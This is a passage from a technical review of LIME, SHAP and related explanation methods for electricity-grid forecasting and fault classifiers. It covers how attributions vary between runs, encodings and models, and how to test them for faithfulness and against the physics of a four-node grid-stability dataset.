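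Treating each group as a single input from the start also saves computation. In the TransnetBW model, it cut the number of predictions per explanation from 4.4 million to 26,000. But the explanation can no longer separate Tuesday's morning peak from Tuesday's evening, which matters if the operator wants to know whether one unusual hour is driving the forecast.

Developers can also remove redundant inputs before training. In Porto, this lowered accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. It makes the explanation shorter and steadier, but the developer's choice determines which input appears on the chart, and the model loses a backup if the remaining data feed fails. SHAP's ranking is a poor guide to what to remove. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which one input influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third directly affects the outcome. The first two add nothing once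 the third is known, but they still receive credit because they are informative in orders where they come before it. Removing an input, retraining and comparing the errors is slower but tests redundancy directly.

A developer can instead redefine the inputs so that they overlap less. Chen and colleagues see this as a promising way to avoid choosing between the two versions of SHAP, since the two versions agree when inputs are independent. In solar forecasting, a natural candidate is the ratio of forecast to clear-sky irradiance, which separates the effect of cloud from the daily and seasonal movement of the sun. A model with this ratio and solar elevation as its main inputs would probably have clearer attributions than one with four kinds of irradiance. However, the ratio becomes unreliable around sunrise and sunset, when both irradiances are close to zero, and it is less obvious to an operator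 than a value in watts per square metre.

A linear model can be trained so that correlated inputs share the credit. Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that tends to spread weight among correlated inputs, and then used the independent version of SHAP. This combination recovered the relevant genes about as well as Lasso with the conditional version. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

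The conditional version is thus the most demanding remedy. Besides computing time, it requires an estimate of how every set of hidden inputs behaves given every set of known ones, and poor estimates produce wrong attributions without any visible sign. According to Gnasso, existing software offers no confidence intervals with proven reliability for conditional importances. Gnasso's method supplies them for a global measure. In a simulation with 500 cases and five independent inputs, its 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. These intervals describe an input's overall importance, so an operator cannot use them to judge how uncertain the attributions for tomorrow's forecast are.

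For most grid forecasts, it therefore makes sense to first remove or redefine inputs that repeat each other, then group the rest. The conditional version is worth the extra work mainly when operators want to know which measurements carry information and are using the model only to find out.

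## When the same prediction gets a different explanation

Even after a developer has settled which inputs a model receives, the explanation of a single forecast can change for four other reasons. LIME and some forms of SHAP use random numbers, so a second run can give different attributions. Someone may record an input differently, for example by rounding temperature to the nearest five degrees. Engineers retrain forecasting models as new data arrive. And the company might have chosen another model that forecasts equally well. An operator with two different charts for one forecast can't tell which of these happened, but an analyst can find out by changing one thing at a time:

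| Source of change | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the tool | Random seed, sample of background data | Model, case, all other settings |
| Encoding of an input | The way one input is recorded | Model, all other inputs |
| Retraining | Training seed or training period | Type of model, inputs, explanation settings |
| Choice of model | Type of model | Data, inputs, explanation settings |

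### Measuring the change

The most direct measure is the change in each attribution, in megawatts or whatever unit the forecast uses. Many people read only the order of the bars, however, so researchers also compare rankings, usually by the size of the attributions without their signs. For n inputs without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [ n × (n² − 1) ]

where d is the difference between an input's positions in the two rankings. Kendall's tau counts pairs of inputs instead:

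τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a solar model has five inputs and the top two trade places between runs. Spearman's ρ is then 0.9 and Kendall's τ is 0.8. Both values would be the same if the bottom two had traded places instead, which an operator would hardly notice. An analyst should therefore also check how often the first input and the top three stay the same.

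With more than two runs, the usual summary is the average correlation over every pair. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses this average to measure how consistent LIME is on images of documents.

### Random sampling inside the tools

LIME draws new perturbed cases each time it runs, so its explanation of the same prediction can change. *S-LIME* (2021) shows this on a random forest of 500 trees trained on breast cancer data. In 100 runs on one case, each limited to five inputs, only three inputs appeared consistently in the explanations. Using more perturbed cases makes the runs more alike, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. The S-LIME method therefore uses a statistical test to choose the number.

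Patel measured the same kind of noise for LIME and SHAP on the frozen census forest, which predicts income from 12 inputs. Patel explained the prediction for each of the 120 people three times with KernelSHAP and five times with LIME. Two runs on the same person had a median Spearman correlation of 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of the total attribution varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between LIME runs as between SHAP runs.

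That comparison gives SHAP an advantage, because KernelSHAP used 60,000 predictions per explanation (1,500 sets of known inputs, each with 40 background rows) and LIME used 5,000. LIME's random error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of perturbed cases, so using 60,000 would cut the error by a factor of about 3.5 and close most of the gap.

Patel also seems to have used the same 40 background rows in every run, which leaves out a major source of noise. The flow on line 4-5 shows how much the rows can matter. Suppose an analyst explains the familiar case against 100 randomly drawn scenarios, then repeats this with 100 others. The average output of each generator differs from sample to sample, so the attributions do too, even though the calculation is exact:

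| Background rows | Generator 2 | Generator 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +82.6, give or take 5 MW | −10.2, give or take 9 MW |
| 1,000 | +82.6, give or take 2 MW | −10.2, give or take 3 MW |

The figures after "give or take" are standard deviations. With 100 rows, generator 3's attribution would be positive in more than one sample in ten. The ranking would be the same in every sample, so a rank correlation would not detect the change of sign.

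*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* tests this on real data by drawing five backgrounds of 100 rows, a size common in SHAP tutorials. The problem was clearest for a neural network on a credit dataset with ten inputs, where the top input differed between two explanations of the same prediction in 43% of the pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the top input stayed the same in 96% to 97% of runs. The attributions moved only a little in all these tests, but the order can still change when several inputs have nearly equal attributions. This happened even for predictions the model made with high confidence.

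Summarising the background by clustering made the runs agree much more closely, but it also moved the explanations away from those calculated with the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three inputs differed markedly from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with clustering, compared with 6% with random rows. Agreement between runs is therefore a poor reason to prefer a clustered background.

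TreeSHAP has no random step if the model and the background data stay the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) ran it ten times on the same input and got identical values. An analyst explaining a tree ensemble can therefore eliminate random variation between runs by keeping the background data fixed. Khan and colleagues partly attribute SHAP's popularity in solar studies to TreeSHAP's exactness and speed.

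### Recording an input differently

Patel then replaced each person's age in the data with the midpoint of an age band, keeping the same forest. The six versions used three, five or ten bands, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, for example, everyone under 41 was recorded as 29. Including the runs for other versions, the experiment produced 3,240 KernelSHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations.

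Both tools' attributions vary between runs, so Patel compared each change with a noise floor, the typical difference between two runs when only the random seed changes. The change in SHAP's attribution to age was 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor across the six versions. LIME's change exceeded its noise floor in only two versions, both with three bands. The factor of 59 is so large mainly because SHAP's noise floor was so low, and the change itself was about two percentage points of predicted probability.

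The rankings and the forest's accuracy hardly changed. The median Spearman correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.979, and the top three inputs were typically the same. But in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the version, SHAP's attribution to age changed by much more than its usual noise while the predicted class stayed the same. A team that checked only accuracy and rankings after changing its data would have missed this.

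SHAP's larger response is not necessarily a fault. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, putting ages into bands is exactly the same as explaining the original model for a person with the banded age, against a background of banded ages. The model receives a different input, so its prediction may change too. Suppose a grid database stored generator 2's output only as one of three equal bands between 0 and 500 MW. Its 15.0 MW would become 83.3 MW, the midpoint of the lowest band, and the predicted flow on line 4-5 would go from −29.9 to −54.6 MW. Generator 2's attribution would also fall by about 25 MW, from +82.6 to about +58 MW. With ten bands, both changes would be less than 4 MW.

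Patel ran LIME with the same random draws before and after changing the ages, while the noise floor comes from comparing runs with different draws. A change below the floor is therefore too small to notice when comparing two ordinary LIME runs, but it is not zero.

These results come from one input to one forest trained on census data from 1994. The factors and the number of bands at which LIME's response disappears may be quite different for a load or solar forecast. The noise floor applies to any model, and so does the finding that coarse rounding can change attributions when accuracy hardly moves. Developers make many similar choices with grid data. They can record wind direction in degrees or in eight sectors, and the hour as one number or as a sine and a cosine, which would split the hour's credit between two bars.

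Encoding a category as several columns can cause a similar split. The neural network in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* predicts the energy use of 2,503 buildings and receives the building type as four yes-or-no columns. The residential and commercial columns had the largest average SHAP attributions, 2.40 and 2.38, against 0.51 for floor area. But 94% of the buildings are one of these two types, so each column nearly determines the other. In the individual explanations, the two columns pushed the prediction in opposite directions, as two copies of an irradiance forecast did. Building type might look much less dominant if the researchers added up its columns' attributions for each building before ranking the inputs.

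### Another model, just as accurate

A company usually explains only the model it deployed. Retraining that model may change the explanations little, as in Porto, where the rankings from five training periods had an average Kendall's τ of 0.89. But the effect depends on the data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling the background did on datasets with a few hundred rows, and less on datasets with about 45,000. Several years of hourly load data would be closer in size to the larger datasets, and a collection of rare faults to the smaller ones.

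Thackshanaramana compared five types of model on 24 public datasets, none of them about electricity. The models were XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost (another form of gradient boosting), random forest and logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes). For each dataset, Thackshanaramana kept only the test cases that all five models put in the same class, calculated SHAP values for every model, and compared the feature rankings for each pair of models. Spearman's ρ was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons.

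| Pair of models | Average Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| Two gradient-boosting models | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random forest and a gradient-boosting model | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Tree ensemble and logistic regression | 0.40 to 0.43 |

In 77% of the comparisons, the two models differed on at least one of the top three inputs, the ones people look at first, and in 8% they had none of the three in common. In the same study, rerunning TreeSHAP produced identical explanations, so even a perfectly repeatable explanation does not show whether another good model would have the same one.

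The 35.4% should be read cautiously, partly because "identical predictions" means only that the models predicted the same class. One model may have predicted a probability of 51% and the other 99%, and their SHAP values should then differ. Logistic regression was also somewhat less accurate on average (79% against about 82%). Thackshanaramana also used TreeSHAP for the tree ensembles but KernelSHAP for logistic regression. These methods can fill in unknown inputs differently, which may explain part of the gap between tree ensembles and linear models.

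A follow-up experiment tried to rule out retraining as the cause. On the same training data, XGBoost models with different random seeds had perfectly matching rankings, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average ρ of only 0.37. But the perfect match is weak evidence, because XGBoost probably trained the same model each time. Its default settings, which the main experiment used, involve no random choices that a new seed would alter. Neural networks start from random weights, and pairs of them had an average ρ of 0.55, with 34% below 0.5.

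Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to joint effects, such as high demand with low wind, which tree ensembles can represent and linear models can't. This fits line 4-5. The line has no joint effects, so a linear regression and an XGBoost model, each trained on generators 2 and 3, would get almost the same SHAP values. But joint effects are not the only cause, since the two equally correct linear formulas for this line gave generator 2 attributions of opposite sign.

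Two models almost never forecast exactly the same number of megawatts, so an analyst would have to choose a tolerance, such as 1% of a plant's capacity, and compare explanations only for hours when the forecasts differ by less than that.

### Tests on energy data

Few grid papers report any of these tests. The solar study by Kuzlu and colleagues, for instance, reports no repeated runs. Papers in other fields often omit such tests too. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) reviewed 187 papers that applied explanation methods in various fields, and 152 did not evaluate the explanations at all.

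Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026) ran one of the better tests of how stable explanations are, using Texas data, in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*. They forecast the next hour's demand from the previous 24 hours of load, weather and calendar data, using a weighted average of two neural networks. The average error was 1.18% on data from 2024 and 2025, which they had kept for testing. They explained the forecasts with DeepSHAP, using a background of 500 training samples chosen to cover all seasons and temperatures. When they resampled this background 20 times, Kendall's τ between the rankings of the inputs was 0.91, so about 19 in 20 pairs of inputs kept their order.

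This ranking averages the attributions over the whole test period, which cancels out much of the noise in individual explanations. The τ of 0.91 therefore doesn't show that the explanation of tomorrow evening's peak is equally steady. It also doesn't cover the study's most interesting result, that wind speed rises from seventh to fourth place during extreme events. That ranking rests on only 142 events, so random variation should be larger, and the researchers report no separate test for it. They trained each model with three random seeds but report only how much accuracy varied, although they could have used the same models to measure how much the explanations varied.

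Repeated-run tests of LIME on load, solar or fault data are harder to find. The end-to-end framework ran LIME ten times per case on the building data and on 12,001 records of currents and voltages labelled as normal or faulty. Its consistency score is 1 when all ten runs agree, but the results are reported only in words. LIME was very consistent on the fault data and more variable for some buildings. The fault data is an easy test because the model has six inputs and classifies 99% of records correctly.

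The framework does score SHAP, but the scores measure how much the attributions change when the inputs change slightly. On the building data, the score was 0.98 for a random forest and 0.72 for a neural network. The most important feature was floor area for the forest and building type for the network, even though the models were similarly accurate (R² of 0.70 and 0.67, respectively). This is a small example, on energy data, of the disagreement that Thackshanaramana found elsewhere.

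*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) tested a load forecast for Norway with integrated gradients, an explanation method for neural networks that is neither LIME nor SHAP. The explanations' consistency scores were at least 0.997 after small random changes to the inputs, but about 0.93 between versions of the model saved at different points in training. Load forecasts depend on slowly changing inputs such as past demand, so small random changes are probably too weak a test.

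### How many positions in a ranking to trust

An average correlation doesn't tell an operator whether the first bar on a particular chart is really ahead of the second. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a measure called k-stability that does. They run a tool 50 times on the same case, which gives each input a range of attributions. They then compare inputs that are next to each other in the average ranking:

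distance = 1 − (area the two distributions share) / (total area they cover)

The distance is 0 if two inputs have the same distribution of attributions and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The k-stability is the number of inputs, counted from the top of the ranking, that are separated by a distance of at least 0.9. If it is 3, the order of the top three inputs is reliable, but the rest of the ranking might change in another run.

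The formula implies that the averages of two attributions with bell-shaped distributions and equal spread must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart to reach a distance of 0.9. Suppose cloud lowers a solar forecast by 6.0 MW on average and humidity lowers it by 5.0 MW, and both effects vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 MW. The gap is only two standard deviations, so the chart should show cloud and humidity as tied.

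Conti and colleagues tested the measure on four small classification datasets, with 50 cases from each. For a random forest, SHAP's k-stability was at least as high as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases. Five runs usually gave nearly the same distances as 50, but on one dataset five runs made the inputs look better separated than they were. None of the data were time series, so it is unclear how the measure would behave on a load forecast that uses 168 past hours as inputs, most of which have similar attributions.

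A high k-stability is not evidence that the ranking is right. Conti and colleagues point out that a tool would get a perfect score if it always returned the same arbitrary numbers. A low score can also be harmless, because two inputs that affect the model's prediction equally should be hard to rank.

Other measures also treat attributions as a distribution. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes indices of how stable explanations are across repeated LIME runs. *RoSHAP* (2026) reruns SHAP on resampled data and gives the highest rank to inputs with consistently strong attributions, but it does not account for the effects of retraining or choosing another model.

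### A procedure for one forecasting model

An analyst can test all four sources of change when the company introduces a model, and again after any major update:

1. Save the trained model and choose about 50 cases, including some extreme hours. Record the tool's version, the background data, the number of samples and, for LIME, the bins and the kernel width.
2. Explain each case 20 times with different seeds. For SHAP, draw a new background each time unless the company has fixed one. The standard deviation of each attribution is its noise floor.
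3. Change the encoding of one input at a time in a way that should not matter, such as finer or coarser rounding. Compare the average attributions with those from step 2, and check whether the forecast itself changed.
4. Retrain the model five times with different seeds and training periods, and explain the same cases with the same background.
5. Train at least one different type of model with similar accuracy. Compare the explanations for cases in which the forecasts agree within the chosen tolerance.

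Twenty runs is a compromise between precision and computation. For bell-shaped noise, five runs would estimate the standard deviation to within about 35%, 20 runs to within 16% and 50 runs to within 10%. Fifty runs are worth the extra computation if people will act on the order of the top few inputs. TreeSHAP with a fixed background needs only one run in step 2. With 21 inputs and 100 background rows, KernelSHAP would need about 209 million predictions for step 2 alone.

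For steps 4 and 5, Thackshanaramana suggests averaging Spearman's ρ over all pairs of models for each case. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. These thresholds were tested on the same datasets they came from, so a grid company should check them on its own cases.

The report for each model should give the noise floor in megawatts, the share of runs in which the top input and the top three stayed the same, the number of sign changes, and the average rank correlation for each of the four sources. It should list extreme hours separately. On the operator's chart, each bar can show its average and its range over the 20 runs, and inputs that the runs can't separate can be drawn as tied. If another equally accurate model gives a different main reason for a forecast, the chart should show that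 reason as well.

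## Testing whether an explanation describes the model and the grid

An explanation can come out the same on every run and still be wrong. To check it, an analyst has to test whether the attributions add up to the prediction, whether they describe what the model does, and whether the model matches the physics of the grid. Line 4-5 shows that these tests are separate, though papers often treat a good result on one as evidence for the others.

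In the familiar case, the attributions have to add up to 72.4 MW. An explanation that gives all of it to generator 2 meets that requirement but doesn't describe the model, which also uses generator 3's output. SHAP's attributions of +82.6 and −10.2 MW add up and describe the model. If the training flows had been recorded with the wrong sign, the model would predict that extra output from generator 3 raises the flow. SHAP's attributions would show this accurately, even though extra output from generator 3 lowers the flow on the real line.

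### Whether the attributions add up

The easiest test compares the baseline plus the attributions with the prediction. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, published in July 2026, scores SHAP's "fidelity" this way:

fidelity = 1 − (average squared gap between the sum and the prediction) / (variance of the predictions)

A score of 1 means there is no gap. The table also gives the framework's stability scores, which are 1 if a small change to the inputs leaves the attributions unchanged. The building models estimate energy use from a building's size, age and type, so they are not forecasts.

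| Task | Model | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | Neural network | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Fault detection | Random forest | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Building energy use | Neural network | 0.998 | 0.719 |
| Building energy use | Random forest | 0.999 | 0.982 |

SHAP's local accuracy nearly guarantees a score of 1.000, so the score is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the explanations are faithful. The score also doesn't depend on how the total is divided among the features. For line 4-5, attributions of +1,072.4 and −1,000 would score 1.

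The test is still useful for finding software errors, such as comparing attributions in log-odds with a predicted probability. The researchers say the forest's value is 0.985 because a tree ensemble is harder to approximate. However, the fault data has only six inputs, which form 64 sets, and both TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP make their attributions add up to the right total. A mismatch in the calculation seems at least as likely a cause.

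Two of the framework's fault cases show that the sum can match the model's prediction whether or not that prediction is right. In a case that the network correctly classified as normal, the baseline is 0.445 and the six attributions total −0.45, so the prediction is about 0, or "no fault". In a case that it got wrong, five of the six attributions are negative and they again total −0.45, so the sum also gives "no fault". The paper says that these attributions "seemed to point to the fault class" and suggests that the explanation may not have reproduced the model's decision. It did reproduce the decision, but the network had apparently missed a real fault.

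The stability scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 0.719 means that the attributions changed by about 28% of their typical size, but the paper does not say how much the inputs changed. If the researchers also added noise to the yes-or-no columns for building type, the network had to make predictions for buildings coded as 95% residential. A low score does not always mean the explanation is faulty, because accurate attributions have to change quickly where the model's output changes steeply.

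### Removing the inputs that rank highest

To test whether an explanation describes the model, researchers usually replace the inputs it ranks highest and see how much the prediction changes. If the ranking is right, the prediction should change more than when they replace other inputs.

The difficulty is what to replace them with. The table shows how the predicted flow on line 4-5 changes when one generator's output is replaced and the other stays as it was:

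| Replacement value | Generator 2 replaced | Generator 3 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | −82.6 MW | +10.2 MW |
| Standard schedule | −53.5 MW | +112.5 MW |
| Zero | +5.4 MW | +164.8 MW |

SHAP's explanation passes when the average is the replacement, because it ranks generator 2 first. With either of the other replacements, it fails, while the explanations from LIME without bins and ELI5's linear regression pass. These numbers equal SHAP's attributions for the three baselines with the signs reversed, so the test mostly checks whether the explanation uses the same baseline as the tester.

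Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) ran such tests on grid signals in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*. Their neural network takes 640 measurements covering ten cycles of voltage and classifies the disturbance, such as a sag (a brief drop), a swell (a brief rise), an interruption or harmonics (a lasting distortion of the wave). It classified 99.4% of 3,000 simulated test signals correctly.

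They used two scores for faithfulness. For deletion, they replaced one-cycle blocks of the signal with zeros, starting with the block that the explanation ranked highest, and recorded the probability of the predicted class after each step. A low average is good because it means that the probability fell early. For insertion, they started from a signal of zeros and restored the blocks in the same order, so a high average is good. They compared LIME and KernelSHAP with occlusion, which slides a one-cycle window of zeros along the signal and records how far the probability drops at each position:

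| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Signals scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.309 | 0.487 | 150 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.423 | 0.487 | 150 |
| LIME | 0.469 | 0.769 | 64 |

LIME returned only zeros for 86 of the 150 signals, probably because its penalty on complexity was too strong for them. The researchers left those signals out, so LIME's average insertion score, which appears to be the best by far, covers only the other 64. On those 64, occlusion scored 0.726, and the difference from LIME was not statistically significant.

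Occlusion's lead in the deletion test is also less meaningful because the test writes zeros over one-cycle blocks, which is almost exactly how occlusion calculates its explanation. KernelSHAP and LIME might have done better with more samples, since each had only 128 to explain 40 groups of measurements.

Zeros are a poor replacement here as well. Voltage is already near zero during an interruption, so replacing it with zeros removes very little, while replacing a healthy cycle with zeros creates something that looks like an interruption. The probability may then drop because of this new disturbance rather than because evidence for the original one was removed. An analyst could avoid such signals by retraining the network without the deleted blocks, but that would test a different network.

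In *Explainability of a Deep Neural Network Model*, Amador García, García Lorenzo and Bello Pérez (2026) also used perturbation to compare LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and time-series saliency on a deep-learning model that predicts a solar park's output. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes along the path from a baseline input to the case being explained, and saliency methods mark the parts of the input to which the prediction is most sensitive. The researchers scored each method's fidelity and continuity before and after perturbing the data. Continuity usually means that similar cases get similar explanations.

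"Fidelity" has no fixed meaning in this literature. In the July 2026 framework, it is the sum check for SHAP but the local R² for LIME, and elsewhere it can mean a deletion test. A SHAP fidelity of 0.99 and a LIME fidelity of 0.80 may therefore measure different things, and a control room should not choose a tool by comparing them. *Towards transparent load disaggregation* (Batic, 2023), a study of models that split a household's consumption among its appliances, is clearer because it defines faithfulness, robustness and complexity as separate properties of an explanation.

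A good faithfulness score is reliable only if nobody designed the model to pass the test. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can build a model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless even though its real decisions depend on an input it should not use.

### Checking against a known disturbance

Simulated power-quality signals allow a different check. The program that generates them also produces the undisturbed wave, so researchers know exactly which measurements the disturbance affected. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi calculated the share of each explanation's relevance that lay inside the disturbed stretch. On the 150 signals, this share was 0.639 for occlusion and 0.625 for KernelSHAP.

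Eight of the 15 types of disturbance raise these averages because they contain a component that lasts for the whole recording, such as flicker or harmonics. Nearly every measurement in those recordings counts as disturbed, so any explanation scores close to 1, even a random one. In the full test set of 3,000 signals, occlusion averaged 0.641 over all 15 types, but the average for the seven types without such a component works out at only 0.23. Occlusion scored 0.44 for swells, 0.36 for sags, 0.13 for interruptions and 0.03 for spikes, which are much shorter than the one-cycle window.

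The effect was large enough to hide the network's failure. When the researchers added strong noise to 750 signals, the network's accuracy fell from 99% to 15%. But for a version of occlusion that combines 100 slightly different copies of the network, the share of relevance inside the disturbance fell only from 0.68 to 0.62. For ordinary occlusion, a related measure of overlap fell from 0.44 to 0.16 on five short-lived disturbance types alone.

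Machlev, Perl and colleagues scored explanations of power quality disturbance classifiers in *Measuring explainability and trustworthiness of power quality disturbances classifiers using XAI*. According to Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, occlusion matched the physical signal most closely in that group's work. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that averaging the occlusion explanations of several separately trained networks improved the match further, although the gain depended on the type of disturbance.

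A poor match may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it correctly describes a network that recognises a sag from the moments when the voltage falls and recovers, and makes little use of the stretch between them. An engineer might be quite happy with such a network. The check also needs simulated data. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi tested their method on real sags from the University of Cadiz too, but nobody had marked the disturbed stretches in those recordings, so they could only inspect the explanations by eye.

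### The four-node grid and its equation

Many papers that apply LIME or SHAP to grid stability use the same simulated dataset, whose governing equation is known. It accompanied *Towards Concise Models of Grid Stability* (Arzamasov, Böhm and Jochem, 2018). In the simulation, one producer at the centre of a star network supplies three consumers. The price of electricity depends on the grid's frequency, which anyone can measure locally. When there is too much power, the frequency rises, the price falls and consumers use more. This scheme, Decentral Smart Grid Control, needs no central computer, but people and devices take time to react, and a late reaction can worsen the imbalance between supply and demand.

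Schäfer, Grabow and colleagues (2015), in *Taming Instabilities in Power Grid Networks by Decentralized Control*, describe each participant as a rotating machine. With θ for its angle relative to the grid's normal rotation, the equation for participant i is

θi″ = Pi − α θi′ + sum over lines of K sin(θj − θi) − γi × (average of θi′ over the T seconds that ended τi seconds ago)

Here θi′ is the deviation from the normal frequency, P is the power produced or consumed, α is the damping and K is the strength of a line. The last term is the reaction to the price, with strength γ and delay τ. Schäfer and colleagues used the same delay for every participant, but the dataset gives each its own, as does the version of the equation in *REDS* (2019), a paper on extracting rules from simulations.

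According to the description on OpenML, a public collection of datasets, α is 0.1, K is 8 and T is 2 seconds in every case. The inputs that vary are:

| Columns | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| tau1 to tau4 | Reaction time of the producer (1) and the consumers (2 to 4) | 0.5 to 10 seconds |
| p2 to p4 | Power of each consumer | −2.0 to −0.5 |
| p1 | Power of the producer | Total used by the consumers |
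| g1 to g4 | Strength of the reaction to the price (γ) | 0.05 to 1.00 |

That makes 12 inputs, of which 11 can vary freely. Two more columns hold the outcome. A small disturbance to the grid grows or shrinks like e^(λt), where the equation determines the possible values of λ. The column "stab" holds the largest real part among these values. If it is positive, the disturbance grows and the label in the column "stabf" is "unstable". If it is negative, the disturbance dies out and the label is "stable".

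The equation also indicates which inputs should matter. Schäfer and colleagues derived the longest delay that the grid can tolerate when all participants have the same τ and γ and react to the frequency without averaging it:

longest safe delay = arccos(−α/γ) / √(γ² − α²)

This limit exists only if γ is greater than α. Repeating the derivation with the dataset's two-second averaging shortens it by roughly a second:

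| γ | Limit without averaging | Limit with two-second averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.7 s | 7.8 s |
| 0.5 | 3.6 s | 2.8 s |
| 1.0 | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |

The grid is always unstable beyond the limit, and other oscillations can still cause problems below it. Reaction time and price response therefore matter a great deal, and the effect of each depends on the other. A five-second delay is within the limit if γ is 0.25 but beyond it if γ is 0.5.

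Power does not appear in the formula and affects stability only through the lines, because a heavily loaded line holds its two ends together less firmly. For a consumer with power p, the effective strength of the line is √(K² − p²). Across the dataset's range of p, this strength falls from 7.98 to 7.75, or by 3%.

The equation treats the three consumers identically, so tau2, tau3 and tau4 must have the same influence overall, as must g2, g3 and g4. The producer's position is different, but when all four machines speed up or slow down together, their reactions to the price add up, and the producer's reaction counts no more than a consumer's.

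### What published studies rank first

Ucar (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Smart Grid Stability Prediction*, trained gradient-boosted trees on the original set of 10,000 cases and on an enlarged set of 60,000. *Hybrid ML-RL Approach for Smart Grid Stability Prediction and Optimized Control Strategy* (2025) explains that the enlarged set contains each case six times, with the three consumers in every possible order. Ucar's SHAP charts rank reaction times and price responses well above power for both sets. The model's own importance scores rank tau4 first for the original data and tau1 first for the enlarged data.

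Sristy, Islam and colleagues (2025) also used SHAP in *Smart Grid Stability Analysis with Interpretable Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, and singled out g3 and tau1. Cifci (2025) compared ten kinds of model in *Interpretable Prediction of a Decentralized Smart Grid Based on Machine Learning*. Ness (2025) reports that Cifci's SHAP analysis pointed to reaction time, power and price response, and uses LIME to explain a new model in *CatBoost-enhanced convolutional neural network framework with explainable artificial intelligence*. In *Smart Grid Stability Prediction Using Machine Learning*, Gurler Ari and Alcin ranked the inputs by mutual information, a measure of how much an input reveals about the label, instead of using LIME or SHAP.

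| Study | Method | Ranked first | Compared with the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ucar | SHAP, both versions | Reaction times and price responses, with power last | Agrees |
| Ucar | Model's importance scores, 10,000 cases | tau4 | Right kind of input, but tau2 and tau3 should be level with it |
| Ucar | Model's importance scores, 60,000 cases | tau1 | Right kind of input |
| Sristy and colleagues | SHAP | g3 and tau1 | Right kinds of input, but g2 and g4 should be level with g3 |
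| Cifci | SHAP | Reaction time, power and price response, in no stated order | Power should matter little |
| Ness | LIME, one case | g2 | Probably not an attribution (see below) |
| Gurler Ari and Alcin | Mutual information | tau1, g1 and p1 | p1 should matter little, and the consumers are missing |

The SHAP studies mostly rank the kinds of input correctly. This is reassuring but not a demanding test, because Ucar found the same pattern from simple correlations with the stability margin, before training any model. The order within a kind is mostly noise. A consumer's number is an arbitrary label, so an operator who read "g3 is the key factor" and went to the third consumer would be acting on a chance result of sampling or training. Sristy and colleagues also call g3 "power load", although it is a price response, so an operator who relied on that description would adjust the wrong quantity.

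Ness's LIME results have a different problem, which is that the paper lists the same three numbers for two different neural networks: −1.59 for input 0, 1.25 for input 8 and −1.34 for input 11. Two networks are unlikely to get identical LIME coefficients to two decimals. LIME's standard display shows the input values in a separate panel, and these numbers probably come from there. If the same is true of the hybrid model, the 1.73 that ranks g2 first means only that this consumer's price response was unusually strong in that case.

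Gurler Ari and Alcin report 98.8% accuracy for XGBoost using only tau1, g1 and p1, which is hard to reconcile with the equation. All three inputs describe the producer, but slow consumers can also destabilise the grid. Their best result, 98.9%, came from compressing the 12 inputs into three combinations. Since the inputs are almost independent, three combinations can capture only about a third of their variation, and the strongest would consist of the power inputs. Another of their models left out all four power inputs because they correlated weakly with the label.

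High accuracy on the enlarged dataset is weaker evidence than it seems. If a researcher splits the 60,000 cases at random, with 80% for training, nearly every test case has a copy in the training data that differs only in the order of its consumers. Ucar found fewer errors on the enlarged data and credits the larger sample, but these copies could also have helped.

### Whether a model received the answer

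If a model received the margin "stab" as an input, it could get every label right by checking only whether the number is above zero. LIME and SHAP would then correctly rank the margin first, but the explanation would contain nothing about the grid. Ucar avoided this by removing the margin before training the classifiers.

Ness's abstract mentions 14 features, and the diagram of the hybrid model shows 14 inputs. According to the text, however, the 14 columns include the margin and the label, and the simplest network has 12 inputs. The paper doesn't make clear which inputs the hybrid used. Its accuracy of 98.23% suggests that the margin was not among them, because with the margin it should have made almost no errors. The number 14 may come from the dataset's documentation, since OpenML's description also mentions "14 features". OpenML has another copy of the dataset without the column at index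 12, which is the margin if the columns are in their usual order and counted from zero.

None of these papers shows that a model received the margin as an input. Gurler Ari and Alcin list only the usual 12 inputs, so their surprising accuracy needs another explanation, or their experiment needs to be rerun.

### Using the equation to check single cases

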